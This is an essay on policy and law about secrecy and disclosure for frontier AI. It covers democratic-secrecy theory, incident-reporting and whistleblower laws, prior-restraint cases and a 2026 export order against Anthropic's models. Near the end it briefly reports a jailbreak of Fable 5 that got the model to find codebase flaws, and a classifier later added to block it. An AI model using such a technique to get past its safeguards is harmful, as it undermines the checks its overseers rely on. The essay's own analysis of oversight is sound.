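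This argument requires only limited disclosure. People can judge whether a risk is acceptable without the weights or the training recipe, as long as they know what the system can do, how dangerous its makers think it is and who is in charge. But they need this information before the decision is made. If a company tells the public after it has handed its research over to the system, it is informing them of a decision rather than asking for their consent.

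### Time to prepare

Employers, hospitals and legislatures can't adapt to something they haven't been told about. A hospital has to find the money before it can replace equipment that a new model could break into, and a legislature may need a year to pass a law. Officials can't use a delay to prepare a hospital, as supporters of delay expect, without telling it something. They can brief selected organisations in confidence, as Anthropic did with its 50 or so Mythos partners, but they are unlikely to think of a small water company or a school district.

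Developers have accepted part of this argument. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* points out that people disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and proposes disclosure rules that would give policymakers evidence for deciding whether to regulate further. Kolt and Brass argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that policymakers could also write better-targeted rules if developers reported safety information to government, industry and civil society. Disclosure could also let outsiders check whether the companies themselves are ready. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security that AGI would require by 2026, when its chief executive had predicted AGI would arrive.

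Anthropic's proposed disclosure rule would have a company publish a system card, a document describing a model and its tests, when it deploys the model. A company that kept a model for its own research might not have to publish the card for months, which is the situation Kokotajlo fears.

Kokotajlo would tie disclosure to capability instead. A company whose systems reached agreed benchmark scores would have to publish its best internal results. It would also have to post its safety case for public comment, let employees criticise it without asking permission, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using. But a hospital would learn little from a benchmark score and would need someone to explain which of its machines were at risk and how soon.

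### Help for careless developers

Openness may help reckless competitors as much as careful critics. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's essay, one sceptic argued that published scores and employees who talk about their work would show other developers which line of research to follow and help them raise money for it. Competitors with access to a model could also train their own on its answers. Kokotajlo responds to the worry about China by saying that its spies will find out anyway, as Soviet spies did about the atomic bomb. But the sceptic noted that American companies probably don't spy on each other that well. The sceptic also suspected that companies which guard their secrets carefully spend more on safety in general, so a disclosure rule that applied to everyone could pass information from them to less careful companies.

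Another participant answered that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already, but that the public doesn't and can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. The sceptic was sympathetic and thought more transparency would probably raise spending on safety, but saw a 2 to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce it.

A better reply is that a company can disclose its system's capabilities without disclosing its methods. The company can announce that the system completes a week of research unaided without explaining how it was trained, so a competitor would still have to find the methods itself. Anthropic similarly let METR publish its speed-up but not the methods behind it.

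The distinction makes outside critics less effective, because they can't tell whether a training method encourages deception if they don't know the method. Kantrowitz made a different distinction, since he wanted cryptographers to publish the mathematical principles behind secret codes and withhold only the codes.

AI Futures Project has since moved in that direction. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026) would publish nearly all AI research, including algorithms and code, but lock up the weights and some of the training data. The plan assumes that the United States and China have already agreed to limit the pace of AI development. Under those conditions, a company would gain little from a dangerous new technique, since every competitor could copy it at once.

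The group estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this plan, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded site but could go home, and 14% if they could neither leave nor send messages out. By these estimates, full publication would leak only 20 percentage points more than a guarded site that researchers could leave. The group calls the numbers very rough and says it has no security expertise. The estimates also apply to a world in which Chinese auditors work in American data centres, so they aren't enough to decide what a company should publish today.

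The METR researcher at Planned Obsolescence likes the plan but calls it "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead. AI Futures Project mentions another drawback that could arise even under much weaker rules, which is that a company that has to publish all its embarrassing results may stop running the tests that produce them.

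### What the public can do with technical detail

Most people can't judge a training method, and even legislators struggle when experts disagree. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled a congressional hearing on nuclear power at which eight Nobel laureates supported him and eight supported his opponent. Kantrowitz wanted to replace such contests with a "Science Court", where scientists would publicly cross-examine each other about the facts and leave the policy to others. Reason describes two trials of the idea. At Berkeley in 1983, two scientists who disagreed about the health hazards of the Love Canal chemical dump cross-examined each other in public. At Dartmouth College in 1985, four scientists, including the prominent critic Richard Garwin, examined the technical basis of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. They found a surprising amount of agreement. Both trials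 were small, and the idea never caught on.

Kantrowitz thought classification made it impossible for the two sides of a dispute to agree, because each could cite secret information that the other couldn't check. Naam and METR have a similar problem in their dispute over how fast AI is improving, because they haven't seen the same data.

Few citizens would need to read the technical material, because academics, journalists and engineers at competing companies could explain it to them and would correct each other's mistakes in public. A nurse can act on the news that a model can break into her hospital's network without understanding the model's architecture, but she needs some assurance that the news is accurate. A company's own summary can't provide that assurance, as the understatement in Anthropic's public risk report showed.

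## The case for limited secrecy under outside checks

Supporters of limited secrecy generally argue that when a developer or a government hides a dangerous detail for a time, it may be enough for someone independent to see the evidence. For example, a nurse who hears about a threat to her hospital's network may not need to see the evidence if an independent reviewer has, provided she knows who the reviewer was and what the company let them see.

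Supporters of limited secrecy under outside checks ask whether citizens have had a chance to accept or reject the rule that permits a secret. Whether a secret meets this standard doesn't depend on how important it is. The standard makes their position more than a midpoint between the other two, since supporters of government control mostly ask how much damage a disclosure would do, and supporters of openness ask how much the public needs to know.

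### A public rule for a hidden fact

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy* that voters need to know what officials are doing in order to hold them to account, but that some policies stop working once everyone knows about them. For example, if a government announces the date of a raid on the local mafia, the suspects will be somewhere else that day (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Publicity*, 2005). According to Chinen's *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (2009), Thompson wanted to keep both such policies and accountability. He would allow a secret if it helps democratic debate about the policy, and if citizens and their representatives can debate whether it really does. He called this second requirement second-order publicity, which means that the public knows the reasons and rules for keeping a fact secret.

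Thompson had already written a more concrete version with Amy Gutmann. Sagar quotes it in order to criticise it in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). Under their version, officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding something. Citizens can decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and review the details afterwards.

Suppose a government tests new models for their ability to break into computers and keeps the pass mark secret so that developers can't train a model to score just below it. Second-order publicity allows this if the public knows that the test exists, what it is for, who runs it and who outside the agency reviews it. Voters could then object that the wrong agency is in charge, that the test ignores biological weapons, or that the pass mark needn't be secret at all. Executive Order 14409 partly meets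 this condition because it disclosed that a classified threshold exists, but the White House hasn't published the testing framework, so the public can't debate it.

Gutmann and Thompson call a secret "shallow" if citizens know that officials are withholding something, and "deep" if they don't know even that. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that a democratic government can have a right to keep shallow secrets. Voters authorise their representatives to make decisions within agreed limits, and those decisions bind voters even when they disagree with them. Voters can authorise a policy without studying its content, so officials can hide the content and keep their authority, as long as somebody can check that they stay within the limits. The argument doesn't cover deep secrets, because people can't respect a restriction they don't know exists. By this reasoning, a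 government could legitimately hide the training recipe of a transformative AI system from the public, but not the existence of the project.

The argument is weakest where it moves from mistaken decisions to hidden ones. A citizen can campaign against a law she thinks is mistaken only if she knows what it says. So the argument depends heavily on the people who do the checking.

Confirming that a secret exists can sometimes give it away. American agencies occasionally refuse to confirm or deny that they hold a document, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a public rule can cover even these refusals, if people have debated the grounds for them and some procedure limits their use. A legislature could, for instance, let officials refuse for 60 days to say whether any developer had reported a system above a certain capability. People would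 then know that a report might exist and when they would find out.

Thompson admitted that second-order publicity fails in some cases. A general debate isn't enough when the controversial part of a policy is specific to one case, officials can't reveal it without ruining the policy, and the effects are irreversible. Chinen discusses the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003, which the public debated vigorously. The government relied partly on classified evidence, and its claims about weapons of mass destruction and links to terrorists both turned out to be wrong. A decision to hand a company's AI research over to its AI systems could be equally hard to reverse. Thompson could offer only a private review by trusted representatives or a public debate in general terms for such cases, and he thought neither usually provides enough accountability.

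### What the overseers get to see

Sagar objects that citizens can't weigh the harm of revealing a secret without learning the secret, so they have to leave that judgement to the executive they wanted to check. He compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Demanding reasons for the secrecy doesn't help much, because disclosing the reasons might be harmful too, and officials also judge that. For half a century, Sagar writes, officials rejected requests for even the most general information about the intelligence budget.

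Bringing in legislators or judges only partly solves this. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned from the news that President George W. Bush had authorised wiretapping without warrants. When somebody sues for the release of classified documents, American judges can examine them afresh, but they nearly always accept the government's prediction of harm because they feel they can't see the whole picture.

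A secret committee may also act on partisan motives. If any member could go public alone, the committee would have no control over the secret, so presumably the majority decides. A majority from the president's party may ignore wrongdoing, and one from the opposition may expose decisions for partisan gain. Citizens can't tell whether either has happened. Sagar repeated the point in his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*, where, according to the Claremont Review of Books, he argued that a small group of legislators with access to every secret would itself come under suspicion.

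*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* collects several replies. Opposition members can sit on the committee, and in Germany the majority and minority parties take turns chairing it. A panel of independent experts can take over where partisanship is the problem. The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser proposes oversight in stages. A small group would hear the secret first and could vote to pass it to a different group, so its members would know that others may later examine their conduct. The committee could also have the power to compel testimony. These replies address collusion better than they address dependence on the executive, because a committee that can demand any document still has to know what to ask for.

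Sagar was writing about intelligence agencies, where the executive holds nearly all the evidence. Evidence about a privately built AI system is more scattered. The developer, its employees, outside evaluators and government testers each have some of it, so an overseer can compare their accounts. METR caught the understatement in Anthropic's public risk report this way. But if the government took over the leading project, as Aschenbrenner expects, the evidence would be in one place and Sagar's objection would apply in full.

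Emergencies are a further difficulty. The Blog of the APA (2026) asks whether necessity is enough to make secrecy legitimate when secrecy keeps people from holding officials to account and shuts them out of decisions that bind them. Sagar adds that the information needed to judge whether there is an emergency may be secret. A president could suspend an agreed disclosure rule by citing a threat from a rival's AI that nobody else can verify. Legislators could reduce this risk by writing into the rule who may declare an emergency and how soon it lapses, though a president willing to break the disclosure rule might ignore these limits too.

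### Methods, capabilities, safety results and goals

Thompson's principle covers how to keep a secret, but not which facts are dangerous enough to need one. Some of the vocabulary for that question comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, even without the details, and an "attention hazard" comes from drawing attention to something already known.

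Model weights are plainly a data hazard. So is a detailed training recipe, though a rough outline of one is closer to an idea hazard. News that a model can find unknown software flaws gives attackers no tool, but they may learn from it what to try. Secrecy works best for details, because people can't unhear an idea, and an obvious attempt to suppress it may draw more attention to it.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, he worries that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives, leaving the leader less time for safety work. He sees openness about safety measures and goals more favorably, whether one cares mainly about people alive now or about all future generations.

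Another company can easily adopt a published safety technique, even if it is careless in other ways. A statement of what a developer wants its system to do, and whom the system should obey, is of almost no use to a thief, and publishing it lets everyone else object. Publishing safety test results is riskier, because people can learn from a report how to defeat a model's safeguards. A developer could disclose a failure at once and publish the details after fixing it, as companies often do with software flaws.

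Capabilities are the hardest case because a broad description of them can encourage rivals, but hospitals and legislatures need that description to prepare. On the third position, it makes sense to publish the description early and withhold the demonstrations that would help an attacker.

The case for secrecy also depends on how easily others can evade a method once they know about it. Chinen cites the intelligence scholar Michael Herman's observation that an enemy who learns that its code has been broken can change the code, whereas its troops eventually have to move in the open, whatever it knows about satellites. The questions in an AI test are like the broken code, because they stop being useful once a developer trains on them. Revealing the test's purpose or the name of the agency that runs it doesn't make the test less useful in this way.

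### Secrets with an end date

If a secret expires on a fixed date, the whole public eventually learns it, and people know how long they have to wait. Jeremy Bentham argued that the harm from publicity ends at some point in each case while the benefit never does, although he conceded that defence and foreign relations might need secrecy indefinitely. Dutch law requires the government to declassify secret files after 25, 50 or 75 years, and Polish officials must review theirs every five years.

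Periods like these are far too long for AI, where a developer may replace its best model within months. Tying the release date to an event would be more useful. Officials could release test questions when they retire the test, and a developer could describe a failure after repairing it. Somebody also has to keep the documents until then. Sagar notes that officials destroyed incriminating papers in the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and that George W. Bush later issued an order letting a sitting president withhold former presidents' papers.

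California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has a clause that comes close to Thompson's principle. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why. The law doesn't say the public can read the unredacted text after the five years.

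### Legislators and evaluators

Officials can brief cleared legislators on a system while it is still secret, ideally before making a decision they can't undo. The public would learn only that the briefing had taken place. Legislators can then question officials in private or refuse them money, but they can't lawfully publish what they heard. *Secrets and Leaks*, Manosevitz's review of Sagar's book for the CIA's journal, reports Sagar's view that Congress can't regulate secret programmes in advance because it relies on the executive for information. Sagar thinks Congress is much better at investigating them after a leak.

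Independent evaluators embedded at a developer can see the evidence before other outsiders do, possibly while the model is still in training. The public hears their conclusions later, without the confidential details. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are the nearest example so far. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders can't enforce these promises. A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would require federal testing.

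An evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill for the next visit has a reason to be lenient. Second-order publicity would help by letting the public see the terms of the visit, including who pays, who can veto wording in the evaluator's report, and whether the developer refused any of the evaluator's requests.

### Reports to a regulator

Incident reports let a regulator learn what has gone wrong, usually within days. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't request the reports under the state's open-records law, but the office has to publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury,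 so the law might not require a developer to report the kind of theft that Aschenbrenner fears most.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross a training-compute threshold, which they can know before training ends. The Commission must publish a list of these models. The technical file is a fairly good example of a shallow secret, since it stays confidential while the public can learn that the model is on the list.

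The most important question for a transformative system is whether these laws cover a model that the developer uses only for its own research. Europe's AI Act applies to models on the market, and its preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes may fall outside it. SB 53 does better because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This partly addresses Forethought's complaint about undisclosed internal models, but the companies write the summaries and only the state receives them.

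### Whistleblowers

Sagar thinks leaks expose abuse more reliably than any official mechanism because they don't depend on the executive's good faith. According to Inside Story, he also thinks they avoid regulators' tendency to side with the people they oversee. Yet he doesn't want the law to permit leaks, because nobody elected the leaker or the reporter, readers can't check an anonymous source, and one part of the government would be authorising its staff to reveal what another part had classified. He sees some hope in competition between journalists. Judith Miller's anonymously sourced reports in The New York Times helped make the case for the Iraq war, and other reporters later exposed how weak her sourcing had been.

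His constitutional objection is much weaker when the secret belongs to a company. An AI researcher who goes to a regulator disobeys her employer, but she doesn't override an elected government. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection against punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem while training a model may not be covered. It also doesn't cover anyone who goes to a newspaper. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill against retaliation in AI companies. But if the government classifies what the researcher knows, she is in the situation Sagar described.

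Protecting whistleblowers also requires some secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recalls that President Trump and his allies demanded the name of the CIA employee who had complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and described this as transparency. Exposing the employee would have discouraged others from coming forward.

### The six kinds of secret

The table applies this position to the six things a developer or government can keep secret. The entries are what the principle seems to recommend, and in most cases no law requires them.

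| What is secret | Who should be able to inspect it | What the public should learn, and when |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | The regulator and cleared legislators, as soon as the developer recognises what it has | A general statement by a fixed date; before then, officials may refuse to confirm it under a public rule |
| What it can do | Evaluators and the regulator, in full | A broad description before the developer hands its research to the system; details useful to attackers after defenders have made repairs |
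| How the developer made it | Evaluators, wherever the method could affect safety | Useful safety techniques early; for the rest, the reason for secrecy and the date of the next review |
| Its weights | As few people as possible; evaluators can test the model without taking a copy | Who holds the weights and whether outsiders consider the security adequate; no automatic expiry |
| Its test results | Evaluators, the regulator and cleared legislators | The conclusions promptly, with every redaction marked; details of a failure after the developer has fixed it |
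| The rules for testing it | Everyone, except for the test questions and perhaps the pass mark | The purpose, the tester and the outside reviewer, before testing begins |

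## What the law lets a government stop a private developer from publishing

A company that has built a very powerful AI system with its own money can usually announce it without the American government's approval. Officials have stronger powers over who may use or receive a technology than over what its owner says about it. They used those powers against Anthropic in June 2026. The main legal doubt is whether export rules cover people who type questions into a website.

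### Information the government owns

American officials usually classify documents under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The order lets them classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had someone else produce it. They must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. A company's discovery about its own model does not meet the first of these conditions, even if disclosing it would be dangerous. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

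A company or its staff can give up this freedom by contract. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without the agency's permission. The government didn't claim the book contained classified information, but Snepp had signed an agreement to submit his writing for review. AI researchers who get security clearances sign agreements too. If government testers tell a cleared researcher how her company's model scored on a classified test, she probably can't repeat the score, though the company can still publish results from its own tests. Under the joint venture that Aschenbrenner expects, the government would pay for the research and could classify most of it.

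The Espionage Act lets prosecutors punish people who pass on defence secrets, but only after the leak. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), an analysis of how American courts might treat limits on AI, explains that officials often prefer to deal with leaks administratively because a public trial could reveal more secrets.

### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, rewritten in 1954, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on making the nuclear material for them, until the government declassifies it, no matter who produced it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, even if a physicist working privately comes up with a bomb design that no official knows about. Under the Act, it is a crime to pass the data on with reason to believe that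 this will harm the United States, and the Attorney General can ask a court to block such a disclosure beforehand.

Only one court has directly ruled on born secrets. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, planned to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The magazine asked the Energy Department to check the technical details. The department asked the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused, the government sued.

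The government's lawyers asked for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, even though the government had written it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. One other justice joined his concurring opinion, but later courts and lawyers have treated those words as the test.

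Judge Robert Warren decided that Morland's article met that standard. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would take away some of its freedom to publish, while wrongly ruling for it could lead to nuclear annihilation. He issued an injunction in March 1979.

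Other people worked out the same design while the magazine appealed. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, described it in a letter that the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. The injunction had delayed it for about six months. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own work secret, so Warren's ruling binds nobody else and the born-secret rule is still law.

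### Patents, ciphers and university research

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. Defence agencies review applications, and if one objects to publication, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years, while one who obeys can claim compensation. At the end of fiscal year 2022, 6,057 orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. Many of those inventions came from the government's own contractors. AI developers can avoid the Act by keeping a training method as a trade secret, as Anthropic does.

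Academic cryptographers ran into these powers in the late 1970s. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the main American society of electrical engineers that people who discussed ciphers at its conferences might be breaking the arms-export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' work himself that autumn, because a tenured professor could better withstand a lawsuit. The following year, the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, for a cipher device, and on Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, for a voice scrambler. Both men went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, still wanted some form of advance review. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials agreed on a voluntary system, in which researchers could send the agency their papers and ignore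 its advice.

In 1985, President Reagan set a general policy for universities in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which says the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government needs to control federally funded research of this kind, it is supposed to classify it rather than invent a looser restriction. But the directive is only a presidential policy, and Congress can override it by law. The directive also defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from a company's proprietary research. A university group studying how to train models can therefore appeal to NSDD-189, but it is little help to a frontier developer that keeps its methods secret.

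The courts came closest to settling the question in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, so he sued in 1995. A district judge held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. Two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew their opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a ruling that binds other courts.

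### What a court might do with AI

The government changed course in both Bernstein's case and Morland's before a higher court could give a final answer, so Mark and Scher have to argue by analogy. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write, discuss and teach them. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, because people don't discuss trillions of parameters one by one and because weights instruct a machine rather than a reader.

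If they are right, a government can more easily restrict access to the finished system than stop someone from explaining how it works. A scheme to classify AI research would face the rule against prior restraints. Marking a paper secret would achieve little by itself, because the government would still have to enforce the marking in court, as it tried to do with the Pentagon Papers. A judge would then want evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 the government could point to what hydrogen bombs had already done in tests. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

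The attacks and breaches by AI agents in the summer of 2026 would give government lawyers more evidence of harm. But a break-in at a company does far less damage than a hydrogen bomb, and the lawyers would have to show that the particular publication was going to cause the damage.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing a model. Courts have accepted licences that affect speech if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, the applicant can go to a judge, and the government must justify a refusal. The government would also find it easier to prove that the danger was serious enough. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid a charity to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack. Lower courts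 have also upheld limits on software for designing untraceable guns, because they saw the limits as regulating what the code does.

They think the main obstacle is the law governing federal agencies. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any major new agency power, and Congress has passed no law requiring approval for AI models. The approach resembles that of the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress debated and passed that act before officials enforced it, whereas the Commerce Department acted in June 2026 without a new law.

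### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, ten days after the president signed Executive Order 14409. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any other country or to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Inside the United States, that term covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some Anthropic employees.

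Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. It published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) the same day. According to the statement, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

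The government didn't publish the letter or its reasons. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent it, and the text became public when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the fullest early account of the government's side, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a jailbreak that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

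Anthropic could still talk about the models after Lutnick's letter stopped people from using them. On the day it got the letter, the company described the order, disputed the evidence and criticised the procedure. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, not from the government.

### Whether using a model is exporting it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, tell a company privately that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

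Officials have often sent private notices like this, known as "is informed" letters, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The regulation targets spies in a short list of countries, but the letter also covered, for example, a Canadian using Fable 5 to draft contracts.

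Anthropic also probably wasn't exporting anything. The export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export, and the advice was still on its website. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

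The department's best reply is probably that repeated access could transfer some of the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. It argues that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules don't count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The article also notes that the rules exempt software its owner has already distributed widely, and Fable 5 was on general release.

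Rozenshtein took a more favorable view of the government's authority, calling it "plausible", but he wrote the day before the text of the letter appeared. He thought that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. The letter, however, restricted the models as a whole and didn't mention particular answers. The department might have won anyway. Cremean (2026) argues that courts defer to agencies on export decisions, and the 2018 Act exempts those decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies.

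Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's legal authority. The government withdrew the restriction a week later.

### How the restriction ended

Anthropic and the government talked every day. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes a 26 June letter in which Lutnick told the company that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

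Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. He wrote in his final letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones. No published rule required a developer to work with officials in this way. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

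Anthropic had added a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, but that it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. It adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why they justified a worldwide shutdown. But this is Anthropic's account of what government testers thought, and the company did find something to repair.

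### The charge that the order was ad hoc

Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk and whether he had tested competing models against the same standard. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure that they believed the 2018 Act required before he could treat the models as an emerging technology.

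Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, answered some of this at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He wouldn't confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, hadn't formally reviewed the letter, and he said they didn't have to.

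The government said it had an evaluation, but neither the company nor the public saw the standard behind it. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told Gold that the government may properly recall a dangerous model, but called this approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Anthropic similarly objected to the approach but wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company argued that no developer could release anything new if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

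The order also does poorly on Mark and Scher's conditions for a lawful licence. Officials decided fairly quickly, but they published no standard for approval and gave the company no detailed reasons. A court might hold that access to a model isn't speech, and then the conditions wouldn't apply, but they are still a reasonable test of fairness.

"Personalized" is harder to assess. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Commerce order as proof that he had been right. The judge called the record behind the Pentagon's measures "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and WNYC reported her conclusion in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.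 But the Pentagon is a different department from Commerce and used a different power. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that month, which suggests that it was worried about more than one company, even if only Anthropic got a legal order.

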